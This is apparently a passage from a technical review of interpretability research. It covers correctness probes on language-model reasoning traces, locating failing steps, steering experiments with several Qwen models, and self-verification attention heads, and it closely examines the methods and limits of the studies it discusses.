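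A probe with a different training design ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. For wrong traces, it was trained to predict the share of continuations that succeeded instead of the final label. For the 8B model, it scored the ruined trace higher than the near miss only 40% of the time. The training target encourages this ranking because near misses by definition have a higher success rate at the last step. The two probes also differed in their training schedule and in which steps they could use, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. The same hidden states support both rankings, and a low score from one probe does not show which kind of failure has occurred.

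A method that directly separates capability gaps from ruined traces is more useful to a developer deciding whether to retry. Subhnil and colleagues built one using transcoders, networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the 8B model, a classifier on these features reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states and 0.65 for the same classifier on ordinary hidden states. The method works only on finished traces already known to be wrong, so the developer would first need another way to detect the failure.

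*PAIR* (2026) finds that after a corrupted prefix, correctness probes may track whether the text is coherent instead of whether it is correct. An inserted error usually clashes with the text around it, so a probe could respond to the clash. But real errors are often followed by reasoning consistent with them. In the invented trace, "The answer is 5" follows from step 3, so a probe that tracked coherence would not flag it.

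### Finding the failing step

Failing steps tend to come late. Their median position was 70% of the way through the 4B model's traces and 75% for the 8B model's. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps *L*:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

They fitted the fraction *f* on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule would pick step 15 of a 21-step trace. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the failing step.

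The rule correctly identified the failing step in 46.9% of 2,289 ruined traces from the 4B model. A probe trained to find that step was right 46.3% of the time, even though it could use the whole finished trace, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. The difference is too small to show that the probe is worse, but the probe offers no practical advantage. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates continuation values, which was right 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

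The ordinary correctness probe scores the failing step lower than other steps, but the difference is far too small to locate the error. For the 8B model, the score was 0.035 lower at the failing step than at the trace's other steps, and only 0.005 lower than at steps at a similar position in the trace.

One reason to be cautious about this negative result is that the labels are noisy, because each comes from only a few continuations. If a prefix has a 20% chance of success and the samples are independent, all eight continuations will fail about 17% of the time, making the prefix look unrecoverable. With four continuations, which the researchers used for part of their 4B data, this happens 41% of the time. The researchers labelled 815 of the ruined traces twice, with different numbers of continuations, and 84 were assigned a different kind of failure the second time.

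The hidden states also came from the wrong positions. The software padded shorter traces to process several at once, but the researchers did not adjust the token positions for the padding, so each reading was taken up to 512 tokens too early. Steps could be as short as 400 tokens, and in about half the traces the reading meant for the final step fell in an earlier one. The researchers did not rerun the experiments with corrected positions. The error also affects the miss rates, because the probe may not have had access to the end of the trace.

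Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more. When they averaged five of the pointing probes, the combined prediction beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) in one of two training setups. So the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step beyond its usual position.

Sampling continuations remains the more dependable method. A search that checked every second step and then narrowed the interval came within two steps of the labelled step in 80% of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same samples that had defined the labels. The search also takes far more compute than a probe, since it checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace, which required at least 26 continuations.

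### Steering a small model

If a model's hidden states contain a direction for correctness, adding that direction during generation might make its reasoning more accurate. Nwadike and colleagues tested this with the small model they had trained on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target and writes "BACK" when it abandons a line of search.

The advantage of the puzzle is that a computer can work out whether each intermediate state is still solvable. Take a smaller version with the numbers 2, 3 and 50 and the target 103. Multiplying 2 by 50 leaves 100 and 3, which add up to the target. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 50, which can make only 10, 45, 55 or 250, so the model has to backtrack. Each state therefore has a label for whether the target is still within reach, as well as a label for whether the attempt eventually succeeds. (The paper's own example of a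 dead end, reaching 425 from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, is in fact solvable: 450 − 50 / (3 − 10 / 10) = 425. This may be only a slip in the illustration, but it would matter if the labels contained similar errors.)

The model solved 71% of new puzzles. Since a probe could predict its success well, Nwadike and colleagues looked for a direction to steer the model with. They used the probe's weights, the difference between the average internal states of correct and incorrect traces, and a vector they optimized, with the model frozen, so that adding it made a correct final answer as likely as possible.

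None of these directions consistently helped, even when reversed. The model fails on 29% of puzzles, so about 74 of the 256 answers in the main comparison would have been wrong without steering, and no setting corrected more than five. The difference between averages corrected five and spoiled four, while the optimized vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering at more points in the trace changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors had other effects, such as changing the length of traces and the amount of backtracking, but these did not improve reasoning overall.

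The experiment covered 236 settings, so the researchers probably didn't just choose the wrong layer or token. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit, because a net gain of one percentage point is only two or three puzzles out of 256. For at least some settings, they also chose the steering strength based on results from only 16 puzzles.

The optimized vector is a less demanding test than it seems because the text before the answer was fixed during training. On failed attempts, the vector had to make a correct expression more likely after a search that had not found it. Such training could produce a vector that influences how the model writes its answer but not how it searches.

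### Attempts with larger models

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of using a correctness probe to improve Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These are ordinary models, which they prompted to solve MATH problems step by step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the first three tests.

| Test | Condition | 3B | 7B |
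|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 53 | 60 |
| | Best strength | 56 | 64 |
| Choosing one of 12 attempts | At random | 56 | 72 |
| | By the probe | 62 | 70 |
| | By majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Asking the model to revise | Never | 60 | 70 |
| | Always | 57 | 67 |
| | Only when the answer is wrong | 61 | 71 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can help predict whether an answer will be right but can't be used to improve it. Their tests are less decisive than this conclusion suggests, because each result has another possible explanation.

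For steering, they changed each hidden state *h* by the formula

h′ = h − α (h · u) u

where *u* is the probe's direction for "error", scaled to length 1. This multiplies the state's component along *u* by 1 − α. With α = 1 the component disappears, and with α = 8 it reverses and becomes seven times larger. But the probe compares this component with a threshold that need not be zero. Suppose the component averages −7 in correct solutions and −5 in incorrect ones. Setting α to 1 moves both to 0, which is further toward "error" than either. The formula therefore doesn't always push the model toward states the probe associates with correct solutions.

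The probe's failure to choose the best attempt may mean that it mainly detects how hard a problem is. For the 3B model, its AUROC over 200 different problems was 0.95. On problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, the average scores for correct and incorrect attempts were only 0.55 standard deviations apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was slightly in the wrong direction, but only 14 problems had both correct and incorrect attempts.

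In the revision test, the model seldom fixed its mistakes when asked. Even when the researchers used the reference answers to pick out the wrong solutions and had the model revise only those, accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so a perfect probe would have done no better.

The fourth test, activation patching, replaced hidden states in a new attempt with those from a correct attempt at the same problem, or blended the two. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. But a hidden state also represents the current token and the model's place in its argument. Blending two differently worded solutions disrupts all of this, so the drop is weak evidence about the correctness signal itself. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted only the error direction, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The published percentages fit a test of about 15 problems, in which case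 the gain is two problems and could easily be chance.

Kirin also failed to improve generation in a looped model whose hidden states partly predict success. The attempts included steering along probe-derived directions, continuing from slightly altered states, running more loops on questions the probe marked as hard, and training a small add-on network to respond to a direction. Another experiment used the probe to choose which branches of the computation to continue, but the branches led to different outcomes too rarely for the experiment to be informative. Kirin limits its conclusion to the methods and sample sizes tested.

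The probe was more useful for handling finished answers. Using it to select which 30% of answers to withhold raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. It was also better than chance for choosing among finished answers, but simple features such as length and token probability worked about as well.

### Attention heads that check an answer

At least one model clearly uses an internal signal of success. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a number puzzle similar to ChainSearch. After training, the model always wrote its attempts in the same format, with "(this works)" or a phrase such as "(not 28)" after each one, so the researchers knew exactly where it would check its result.

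The researchers expected the model to check a result by comparing it with the target number in the prompt, so they looked for attention heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just reached that number. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads. On 300 puzzles that the model had solved, they switched these heads off whenever it was about to check an attempt. In nearly every case, the model rejected its correct solution and kept searching.

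Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, was enough. Lee and colleagues found them by calculating how strongly each head's weights activate later components that make words such as "success" more likely. When they ranked the heads by similarity to the direction of a correctness probe, they had to switch off 17 heads to get the same effect. The probe's direction was therefore related to the mechanism but less useful for finding its most important parts.

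They also added the probe's direction to the hidden states to steer the model toward "correct". In one example, the model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It first tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but miscalculated the result as 113. With steering, it then reached 52 and wrote that it had found the solution. The steering changed the model's verdict but didn't make the answer correct. The paper gives only three examples of this kind, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

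The mechanism is less concentrated in a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had to switch off hundreds of heads. Even then, the model usually called a correct solution wrong but corrected itself a moment later. In the Qwen model before its CountDown training, the three heads had only a partial effect. Reinforcement learning on a single task may have concentrated the checking in a few heads.

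CountDown is also unusual because the prompt contains the number that a correct solution must produce, whereas no single token supplies the knowledge needed to check a proof or a physics problem. The experiment shows that a model can rely on an internal signal when it accepts or rejects a result, but it doesn't show that a model uses the broader signal that predicts whether a long attempt will succeed.

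### Why a readable direction may not work for steering

A probe can use any pattern that separates correct from incorrect attempts, even one that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are both 1 when an attempt will be correct and −1 when it won't. If later layers use only the first number, a probe can still predict correctness perfectly from the second. Changing the second number would then change the probe's output but not the model's answer.

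A probe may also use some numbers to cancel out noise in others. Let *c* be the correctness signal and *n* something unrelated, such as the position in the trace, and suppose the hidden state contains these two numbers:

h = (c + n, n)

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because (c + n) − n = c. Changing a state from c = −1 to c = 1 requires adding (2, 0). Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), also raises the probe's output by 2, but partly by lowering n, so the state now looks like it comes from a different position in the trace. The difference between the average correct and incorrect states would give the right direction here if n has the same average in both groups. This is why it was useful for Nwadike and colleagues to try several methods.

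The direction may also represent something that steering can't improve. If it represents the problem's difficulty, steering along it doesn't make the problem easier. If it represents the model's assessment of whether a result is correct, steering can make the model accept a wrong answer, as in Lee and colleagues' examples.

For the same reason, a model may still use the signal even if raising it doesn't improve accuracy. If a model rechecks its work whenever the signal is low, raising the signal throughout the trace would stop the rechecking, and accuracy might fall because the model had been using the signal well. A better test is to remove the signal and see whether the behaviour that should depend on it changes, as Lee and colleagues did with the heads that check a result.

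Conversely, a direction can steer a model even when probes can't decode it. Subhnil and colleagues cite Nadaf (2026), who studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector steered the output even though three methods had failed to decode the answer from the hidden states.

### What early stopping shows

Zhang and colleagues, who trained probes on intermediate answers, give a different argument that models fail to use the signal. They stopped a model as soon as the probe's confidence in its latest answer was high enough, which cut token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. They reason that the model would have stopped by itself if it had been using the same information.

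The saving shows that the model wrote text it didn't need, but it might have done so for other reasons. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards correct answers and gives little or no reward for short ones. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that a model usually keeps a correct answer once it has found one, so a model trained this way loses almost no reward by continuing. A model could therefore have a good internal estimate of its success, use it to decide which answer to keep, and still write several more checks.

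*First Try Matters* suggests that stopping at the first answer, without a probe, would save a comparable share of tokens with a small loss of accuracy. The probe's contribution is therefore its improvement over simple rules like this one, not the whole 24%. Even a large improvement would show only that the probe's score is useful to a developer, since the model might be using the same information for something else.

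The probe's score may also partly reflect whether the model is about to finish or recheck its work. If so, the probe is measuring a decision the model has already made rather than information the model fails to use.

Zhang and colleagues' results leave open whether the models they studied use the signal. A direct test would compare answers at the same point in their traces to see whether the model is more likely to stop after those with high scores. If it is, researchers could then change the signal and see whether the stopping point moves. Lee and colleagues came close to this on one narrow task. Their model stopped when it classified a result as correct, and it kept searching when they switched off the attention heads that made the comparison.
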